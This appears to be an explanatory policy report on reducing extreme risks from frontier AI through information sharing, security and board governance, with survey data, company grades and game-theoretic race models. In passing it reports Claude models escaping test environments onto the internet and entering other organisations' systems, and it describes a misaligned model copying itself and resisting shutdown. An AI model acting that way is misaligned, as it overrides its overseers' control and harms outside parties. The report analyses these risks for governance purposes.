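# Information sharing, information security and board governance as ways to reduce extreme risks from frontier AI

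## What are the three levers, and which risks are they meant to reduce?

Information sharing, information security and board governance are three measures for reducing the largest risks from advanced AI. A company that uses all three tells governments and other developers what it learns about the dangers of its systems, protects those systems from theft, and has a board that can overrule management on safety. These measures are levers in the sense that they affect the AI only through the company.

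Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The definition in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) also requires that a frontier model differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities, which makes it harder for researchers to understand. Laws often define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to check. Frontier developers are companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

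Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it applies if it finds them.

An extreme risk is a risk of very large-scale harm. Shevlane and colleagues suggest a scale of tens of thousands of deaths, or economic or environmental damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. They also include severe disruption of the social and political order, such as war between states or a significant decline in the quality of public debate. A decline in public debate would be much harder to measure than the other harms.

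### Three routes to disaster

The most familiar route is misuse. A customer may use prompts to get around a model's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), or a thief may copy the weights and run the model without safeguards. Even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail when they try to cause harm on this scale, as Shevlane and colleagues point out, but a model that supplied the skill they lack could help them succeed.

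Harm can also begin unintentionally inside the developer. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) says that developers train a model with a reward signal that only partly captures their intentions, and on data that cannot cover every situation the model will meet. As a result, the model may pursue goals that nobody chose. If it is skilled enough at hacking and persuasion, it might copy itself across servers and resist attempts to stop it, and people could permanently lose control of it.

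Much milder accidents have already happened. The Infosecurity Magazine article *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed test incidents. None came near the scale of harm defined above, but they show that a model can cause trouble before customers use it.

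The remaining route is a reckless decision made under competition. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies, militaries and governments may cut corners on safety to gain an edge. A hurried release does its damage through misuse or an accident, like the other routes, but it needs a different remedy because the managers may know the risk and go ahead anyway.

Information sharing is meant to let governments and rival developers learn what a developer knows about its own model. Without it, an agency cannot prepare hospitals for a kind of attack it has never heard of, and a rival may repeat a training mistake that another company has already made. Information security is meant to stop outsiders from taking what a developer has built. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to plan for insiders and the model itself as well as outside attackers, so some of the same controls also help against loss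 of control. Board governance is meant to check managers, who can override colleagues' safety concerns under commercial pressure, by including independent directors (people with no management role and no material tie to the company).

The three levers only partly address these risks. Protecting the weights does not stop a customer from jailbreaking the public version, and a well-informed board can still judge badly. None of the levers makes the model itself safer, because that takes technical work on training and safeguards.

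### An example: a model that is good at hacking

By April 2026, Anthropic had found that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could give serious help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model could also write code to exploit such flaws. In one test, it reproduced known vulnerabilities and built a working attack on the first attempt 83.1% of the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

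The makers of flawed software must be told first, because only they can repair it. Anthropic reported flaws to them privately. Full publication would have helped attackers, so for many flaws that had not yet been repaired it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew without revealing it now. Governments also need to know, because they protect power grids and hospitals. Anthropic says it briefed senior US officials before the launch, including staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, as Platformer reported in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Rival developers have a claim to be told as well. The head of Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities told Axios that other companies would have similar models in six to 18 months, which limited the time defenders had to prepare.

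Much of this information sharing is still voluntary. A June 2026 executive order created a federal review of the most advanced systems, lasting up to a month before release, but developers can decline to take part (Newsday, 2026). In August, the leading companies agreed to another voluntary arrangement for government review, but its terms were not public (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

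Information security must above all protect a model's weights. The research organisation RAND grades this protection from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker a developer could probably withstand. Access to the running model needs guarding too. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners and some 40 other organisations, which were to use it to find and repair flaws. But a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reportedly did not use it for hacking, and nobody in this account stole the weights. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems, according to Arab News's *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

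In April, Anthropic's own management held Mythos back from general release. The Next Web, in *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, called it unusual for a private firm to decide alone who would get access. The case is a weaker test of restraint than it looks, because Anthropic told Axios that it had never formally planned a general release of this version. If management had wanted one, the board would have been the body inside the company with the authority to refuse.

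A government can also stop a company's model. In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two successor models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that users could get round their safeguards. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company responded by switching both off worldwide. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. At the administration's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. In Anthropic's case, the government intervened abruptly, and after Fable 5 had already been released to the public.

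### Sharing, reporting and responding

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), distinguishes "information sharing" from "incident reporting", terms that people often use interchangeably. The FMF is the industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange safety information. The last row of the table below applies the paper's distinctions to the Mythos case.

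| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, usually ahead of any event | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties, each giving and receiving | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
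| Mythos | Briefing officials on what the model can do | Notifying an authority of the unauthorised access, if it met the legal criteria | Finding and closing the route through the vendor |

Sharing and reporting fail in different ways. Sharing depends on trust, and the FMF expects companies to stop doing it if they fear that what they volunteer will lead to penalties or lawsuits, or help their competitors. Reporting is usually a legal duty, so it depends heavily on how an incident is defined. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents. The FMF argues that serious cases will be lost among trivial ones if a definition is too broad, and that companies will each apply it differently if it is vague. It would leave near misses to voluntary channels. As an industry body, the FMF has an obvious interest in narrow duties, but its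 concern about too many trivial reports is reasonable. A reporting law also achieves little if the office that receives the reports has no staff able to act on them.

The Frontier Model Forum's scheme covers only information sharing. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange three kinds of information: weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to access or manipulate the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum stated in slides for a May 2026 workshop that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

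Older texts use different terms. Shevlane and colleagues (2023) use "incident reporting" to mean telling other developers, outside bodies or regulators about worrying test results. Most of this would now count as information sharing.

### How the levers entered policy

Their paper, published in May 2023, already contains much of the programme. It recommends that developers report test results outside the company and apply strong security to dangerous models, and that governments require external audits. That July the Biden administration secured promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The seven companies agreed to testing carried out partly by independent experts, to sharing information with one another and with governments, and to protecting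 unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders.

In a paper first circulated later in 2023, Bengio and colleagues argued that voluntary promises were far too weak. They wanted regulators to require incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and to give external auditors deep access from the start of a model's development. For exceptionally capable future systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development, halt it, and require security that can withstand state-level hackers.

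*Science* published their paper on 20 May 2024. The next day sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had joined the UK government's list (2024) by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The companies also renewed the promise to protect unreleased weights, and agreed to give their home governments details too sensitive to publish.

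Boards were a late addition to these texts. The 2023 commitments do not mention them, and the Seoul signatories promised only "internal accountability and governance frameworks". The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies, does refer to an independent board committee.

This history roughly follows the path that Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sketched in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*: companies experiment, good practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them and legislators write them into law. Reporting is now written into law, at least in California, but much of the rest still relies on promises.

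### Agreement, and the sceptics' charge

People with very different forecasts for AI support some of these measures. In November 2025, two groups of forecasters and researchers jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. One group thinks AI will more likely than not match top human experts at nearly everything within a decade, while the other expects gradual change like that brought by electricity. Both want compulsory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They argue that secrecy would obstruct oversight whichever forecast proves right. The essay does not discuss theft or boards, so it is evidence of agreement only about information and audits.

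The appeal of information security and board governance has to be inferred, but that is not hard. Protecting the weights also protects a company's most valuable property, and companies already have boards. Opponents of regulation can accept these measures as good management, while supporters can treat them as groundwork for law. That may be why a president who resists new AI rules endorsed outside checks similar to those his predecessor obtained.

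Sceptics reply that measures so easy to accept leave the important decision with the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. According to Nautilus, in *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the psychologist Gary Marcus noted that it contained nothing about slowing down, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development and for regulation only weeks before. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, report that a campaign called Team Human instead wants an international agreement to slow AI.

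The charge also has force against the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to stop but let each company set the thresholds that would trigger it, with government input only "as appropriate". Defenders of the levers can answer that nobody outside a company can halt a danger they have not heard about, and that the US government did intervene in June 2026. Companies also hold models back themselves. Nautilus notes that in the week of the Accord, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. But these decisions were all about who could use a finished model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities, it had already trained the model and was using it internally, and it had not needed any outside body's approval for the training.

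## How do experts rate the three levers, and how far do companies commit to them?

Researchers have compared the three levers by surveying experts about which measures would work and by grading companies' written commitments. Together, the results show where expert opinion and company policy differ widely, but they don't measure how much risk each lever removes.

### What experts think would work

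The broadest comparison is *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. It asked how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks if providers of large general-purpose models carried it out. The risks, taken from the EU's AI Act, were disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm. Experts answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know" or "not feasible".

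The table shows the share of experts who agreed somewhat or strongly for each of the four measures closest to the levers. The last column shows how many experts put each measure among the ten they would combine.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% |
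| Risk-focused governance structures | 74% | 59% | 79% | 63% | 49% |
| Transparent governance structures | 67% | 61% | 67% | 61% | 32% |
| Advanced information security | 63% | 49% | 66% | 36% | 41% |

Reporting and sharing scored highest of the four by a wide margin. Uuk and colleagues count it among the three strongest measures on their list, along with audits by outside bodies and risk assessments before release. But the item covers incidents, near misses and security threats together, so it combines formal notice to an authority with voluntary exchange, which the Frontier Model Forum keeps separate. The 91% figure therefore does not show which of the two experts prefer. Their written comments lean towards reporting. Many compared it to reporting systems in industries such as aviation, several wanted near misses included, and one warned of information overload.

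The governance item also combines several measures, including board risk committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards, internal audit teams and rules that require several people to authorise a decision. An expert who cared only about internal audit could have agreed with it. Uuk and colleagues also report that experts thought less of measures that rely only on a company's internal processes, unless these included independent oversight.

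The table understates expert support for information security, which looks like the weakest of the three levers. In each risk area, between 21% and 25% of the experts answered "I don't know" about it. Among those who gave an opinion on CBRN risks, about 83% agreed that it would help. Many respondents specialised in subjects such as elections or discrimination, and may have had little reason to think about model theft. The 36% figure for bias is also little evidence against security, because a stolen model is no more biased than the original. No expert called advanced security infeasible, but the survey used "not feasible" to mean that the science was too immature. It did not cover cost, a more obvious objection to very strong security.

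The ratings in all four rows cover only some of the extreme risks from AI, because loss of control over AI was not one of the risk areas. The researchers also asked respondents to imagine that the law already required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator was watching. This is a reasonable way to isolate the value of an idea, but it favors reporting in particular, because it leaves out the problem of understaffed agencies.

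The sample was also lopsided. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people, and a quarter replied. AI safety specialists made up 38% of respondents and people from industry only 8%, about half industry's share of the invitations. The researchers suspect that people most worried about AI were overrepresented.

Schuett and colleagues had much better access to the companies. In spring 2023, 51 of the 92 experts they invited answered their survey, and about half of those 51 worked at AI developers. They also asked a different question, which was whether companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) *should* adopt each of 50 practices. Respondents supported nearly all of them, with average agreement of 85%, so a figure from this survey means little unless it is compared with that average.

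Security measures rated well on that comparison. Protection against espionage got 97% agreement, and 88% wanted security that would eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. Reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other developers got 96%, and sharing threat intelligence among companies got 92%. The board measures were closer to the average or below it, with 86% for an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, 81% for a board risk committee and 79% for a chief risk officer. Some of these questions were optional, and only 37 or 38 people answered the ones about espionage, threat intelligence, risk committees and risk officers.

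Support for sharing was much lower when the information concerned an upcoming product. Only 73% agreed that developers should notify a government before deploying a powerful model, and only 42% agreed that they should notify other developers, which was the lowest figure for any of the 50 practices. Respondents from the companies supported notifying governments less strongly than academics did (an average of 0.5 against 1.5, on a scale from −2 to 2), but with so few people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant. It is still what one would expect if companies were less comfortable discussing their plans than past accidents.

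Security probably does so much better in the 2023 survey partly because respondents were familiar with it. Only one of the 51 answered "I don't know" about security on the level of an intelligence agency. Schuett and colleagues are likely the better guide on this lever because half their respondents worked for the companies that would have to implement the security, although their survey is now more than three years old.

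Neither survey asked people to choose between measures at a given cost. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that their survey's abstract wording raised agreement. For instance, the espionage item asked whether companies should take "adequate measures", which is hard to oppose. Experts who agree on that may still disagree about whether a company should delay a model by a year to protect it from espionage.

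### What companies have put in writing

Company policies fall well short of these preferences. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the organisation SaferAI graded the safety frameworks that twelve developers had published following the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they gave a percentage score, quoted the relevant passage, explained the score and suggested an improvement. They then weighted the criteria to get a total. They deliberately set a high standard because they think the public may expect as much assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries.

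No company came near a full score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. That is three times the median, but only slightly more than half of the full score.

Governance has the widest gap between the median score, 20%, and the score a company could reach by copying the best practices of all its peers, 75%. The governance criteria cover decision-making, audit, board-level oversight and transparency to outsiders, so they include part of the information-sharing lever. Information security falls under "risk treatment", together with safeguards against misuse and risk monitoring. The median for that group was 21%, and copying peers' best practices would give 54%. The 21% is an average across all of those subjects, so it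 does not measure security alone.

Some of the governance scores are very low. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because it describes a similar position in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any leading developer had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, and called this a noticeable gap. More than two years later, most companies had still not committed to a chief risk officer or an internal audit team in their frameworks.

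Technical difficulty is a poor excuse for this, because a company can set up an internal audit team without a scientific breakthrough. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still under development. Setting a tolerable level of risk does seem hard, since every company scored below 25% on it. Measures against loss of control were also badly underdeveloped, with most companies describing research directions instead of safeguards.

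The wording of the frameworks is also a problem. Many companies write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", and do not make clear who makes the final decision. Several compare their risks with those of competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Vague language may also protect companies legally. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but it is difficult to prove that a company has violated an imprecise commitment. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

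The researchers acknowledge that these scores have limits. They checked only whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The criteria are also partly the researchers' own, since they follow a risk management scheme whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is on the team. Criteria based on a different idea of good risk management would produce different percentages. The comparison with peers is harder to dismiss, because each of those commitments has already been made by at least one company.

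### Whether the grades have moved

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies on more than their frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, collects public documents, test results and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of seven researchers and governance experts then grades each company from A to F in six domains. Each panel member decides how to weight the 37 indicators, and the institute averages their grades without publishing the individual ones. The latest edition appeared in July 2026 and uses evidence up to 3 June.

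The table combines the overall grades from the Future of Life Institute's scorecard with the two domains closest to the levers.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 | Governance and accountability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D+ |
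| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

Eight of the nine companies scored higher on information sharing than on governance, and the ninth, Meta, got the same grade for both. The index has no separate domain for information security, so it cannot rank all three levers.

The Future of Life Institute uses the term "information sharing" broadly in its grades. It praises Anthropic, for example, for publishing its model specifications and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), which is useful to the public but quite different from warning a government about a dangerous capability. In its evidence for the winter 2025 edition, the institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic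 had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than "ASL-2" protection on the company's own scale. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share relevant information with governments about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four have fallen since the winter, three stayed level and only Meta rose. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, while DeepSeek fell to 0.47, well below the 1.0 needed for a D. The leaders look better when compared with the 2024 edition, in which Anthropic got a C and the other five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, got D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum. The institute has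 since changed the list of companies and added indicators, so comparisons across the editions are only rough.

The weakening of companies' pledges is more worrying than the change in their letter grades. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Stelling and colleagues had already found framework revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic still kept its C+. Because the overall grade averages many other things, a company can evidently keep its grade after withdrawing a promise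 that bears directly on extreme risk.

The institute also advises OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

The four surveys and audits reach similar conclusions, but they are not independent. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both surveys. Risto Uuk, the lead author of the 2024 survey, worked at the institute that publishes the index. Stuart Russell and Robert Trager answered the 2023 survey and sat on the 2026 panel. Many of the criteria in the framework audit include practices that Schuett and colleagues had found to be popular. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it means that much of the agreement comes from one community of people who take extreme risks seriously. The agreement will therefore do little to persuade sceptics who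 doubt that community's judgement.

Good policies don't guarantee good conduct either. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company. A company may also do more than it publishes. Z.ai has no published safety framework and got an F for governance. Yet it told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had a written emergency plan with a named incident commander, had run at least one full live drill in the past year, and could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. If this is true, an audit of published frameworks would have missed these measures.

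## When does sharing information make AI development safer, and when more dangerous?

Experts generally favour information sharing, but fewer than half of those surveyed in 2023 thought that developers should tell one another before deploying a powerful model. Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a coming product. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, suggests there is also a safety reason, because a developer that learns how close its rivals are may take less care over safety to stay ahead.

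### What sharing could achieve

The most concrete benefit of sharing information is early warning. Suppose a developer discovers partway through training that its new model can break into the control systems of power stations. If the right people learn this early enough, they can fix the flaws before the model is released. A proposal called coordinated disclosure sets out a route for such warnings. It borrows from the private reporting of software flaws, which Anthropic used for the flaws that Mythos found.

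The route starts with a finder, who may be an independent researcher or work for the developer, an outside testing organisation or a government. The finder sends the evidence to a coordinator, ideally an office inside government. The coordinator judges how serious each report is and passes important ones to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm. In the power station example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would check the finding and alert the National Security Council, while the developer tightened its security and restricted the model. Agencies and the developer would then use the model to find flaws in several industries. If a hostile state built a similar model a year later, it would find much less to attack.

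Other dangers require different defenders. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for sequences that a model might help someone design. If the danger is loss of control, the developer has to contain the model or shut it down.

The scheme depends on defenders having a head start. It fails if hostile actors already know about the capability and have a model with it, so theft of the weights could defeat the scheme. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that once AI makes it almost free to search for software flaws, attackers will find them whether or not anyone discloses them. It argues that defenders' only remaining advantage will then be having the newest model while attackers are a generation behind. If that is right, a written warning is much less useful than early access of the kind Anthropic gave its Mythos partners.

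Warnings could also come before training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that companies disclose when a large training run will start and end, how much computation and what data it will use, and how capable they expect the model to be. They could also disclose where the data centre is, how they will protect it, and how many weeks outside testers will get. Testing bodies could then reserve staff. Governments could check the figures against one another because computation and data roughly predict capability, so a company that reported a huge training run but expected a modest model would face questions. Belfield thinks the burden would be small because companies must already know all this to plan the run.

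Sharing also spreads knowledge of mistakes. A developer that learns how someone bypassed a rival's safeguards can test its own against the same method. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) want developers' safety reports to include near misses, which public databases of AI incidents mostly leave out. They also expect reporting to improve conduct, since a company that must show its test results to outsiders has more reason to invest in safety. Reporting would also help governments write better rules. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, did not address general-purpose models at all.

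The remaining benefit is reassurance, because a developer that can see its rivals being careful has less reason to hurry. Unlike early warning, reassurance works only if rivals learn something about one another.

Kolt and colleagues propose giving different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive details of training runs, computing resources and planned uses. Test results, incidents, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to developers that contribute reports of their own, so that companies can't take information without giving any.

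Fears about trade secrets, reputation and lawsuits can discourage developers from sharing information. A legal duty to report test results could lead some developers to test less. Kolt and colleagues propose anonymous reports to other companies, legal protection for those who report, and deposits that companies get back as they keep their promises.

These remedies do not fully separate safety information from competitive information. A method that makes a model follow instructions better is both a safeguard and a product improvement, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. Evidence of a dangerous capability is a bigger problem, because it shows rivals how advanced the model is. Removing the company's name helps little if only three or four companies could have built the model.

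### A race in which ignorance is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument against revealing capabilities. It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability c, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

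A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. When μ is large, most capability gaps between teams are too wide to close by dropping precautions.

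Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

**No information.** Neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, so both choose the same s and each has a one-half chance of winning. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is ε/2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εs/2. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, it runs an extra risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/2. The loss exceeds the gain whenever s is below 1, so both teams choose complete safety and the probability of disaster is 0. For other values of μ, e and n, s = μ/(en), up to a limit of 1.

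With **private information**, each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's. A strong team can take precautions and still expect to win, while a weak team has little chance unless it cuts them. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), which is x/2 in this example.

The same comparison of gain and loss confirms it. Scores rise half as fast as capability, so lowering s by ε lets a team overtake rivals up to 2ε more capable than itself, which adds ε to its chance of winning. The prize is worth x/2, so the gain is εx/2. The team would have won anyway with probability x/2, so the loss is also εx/2. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3, the mean of the higher of two random draws between 0 and 2. Its average safety is therefore 2/3, and the probability of disaster is 1/3.

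**Public information.** Each team knows both teams' capabilities, which differ by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must drop its own safety below s − Δ, so it can expect at most s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, which is zero when e = 1. In that case, it will undercut the leader whenever s is greater than Δ. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to Δ (or Δ/e in general), where the second team no longer gains from undercutting. Complete safety requires a gap of at least 1, and the gap is smaller than that three quarters of the time. Averaged over all possible gaps, the probability of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%.

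Two example races show how information about a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. If the teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.95, leaving a 5% risk. If it can also see its rival's, it lowers safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. But if the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, public information removes a 40% risk entirely, because the leader learns that its rival is too far behind to threaten it. At μ = 2, public information adds more risk in close races than it removes in one-sided ones.

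The table applies the formulas to two teams under different conditions.

| Enmity and maximum capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the bottom row, where enmity is low and cutting corners is a powerful way to get ahead, public information is safer than private information, the reverse of the usual order. The table also shows that at μ = 2, halving enmity reduces risk from 42% to 23%, while hiding capabilities reduces it only to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, so even in this model, openness could be worthwhile if it made companies less hostile.

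The zero in the top row is poor evidence for secrecy. It lies exactly on a boundary, so any smaller μ would give a positive risk. It also assumes that teams don't know their own capabilities. That was a fair simplification in 2013, when nobody knew what it would take to build powerful AI, but frontier developers now test their models extensively. Their choice is therefore between private and public information, where the risk differs by nine percentage points in the top row and four in the middle row.

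### If a small lead doesn't settle the race

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, however narrow the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption and adds luck to a race between two states for a military technology. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and over 99% at m = 50. Armstrong's race is the limit as m goes to infinity.

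With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is the most dangerous condition only when m is above 6, and that private information is worse below that. As m falls, luck matters more and a state gains little by undercutting a close rival on safety, so two well-matched states that know each other's strength quickly become more careful. States that know only their own strength adjust more slowly, and the weak ones still take risks because they expect to be behind. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private information at every m.

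Making information public can add very little risk, even in a very decisive race. For the same μ and enmity, Armstrong's formulas give a disaster probability of about 49% whether information is private or public.

Two Cold War cases illustrate how disclosure could slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages. US officials believed they were far behind and hurried to build their own, but by 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly demonstrated that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, which led the US government to speed up a satellite programme it had not treated as urgent. These cases make the mechanisms plausible, but they were picked to fit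 the theory, and the number of missiles a country builds is a poor measure of how carefully it builds them.

Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and progress is predictable, which describes much of frontier training. But several companies sell models of similar ability, and coming second has not put any of them out of business. That could change if one company's AI began improving itself much faster than its rivals' systems.

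In their model, if the loser can also cause a disaster, competitors take fewer precautions under all three information conditions, because each gets a smaller share of the benefit of its own care. Runners-up in AI train and release powerful models, so assuming that only the winner is dangerous probably makes AI races look safer than they are.

### Restraint that depends on seeing the rival

In both models, competitors choose once and cannot react. Real companies can slow down, watch what the others do and speed up again, so openness has another use. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate between those two speeds. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently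 end their profits.

The firms race if this risk is low, and slow to the pace of safety knowledge if it is high, even without a government forcing them to. At levels in between, either outcome can sustain itself. When two firms are equally advanced, holding back together pays more than racing once the risk outweighs the faster profit growth that racing brings.

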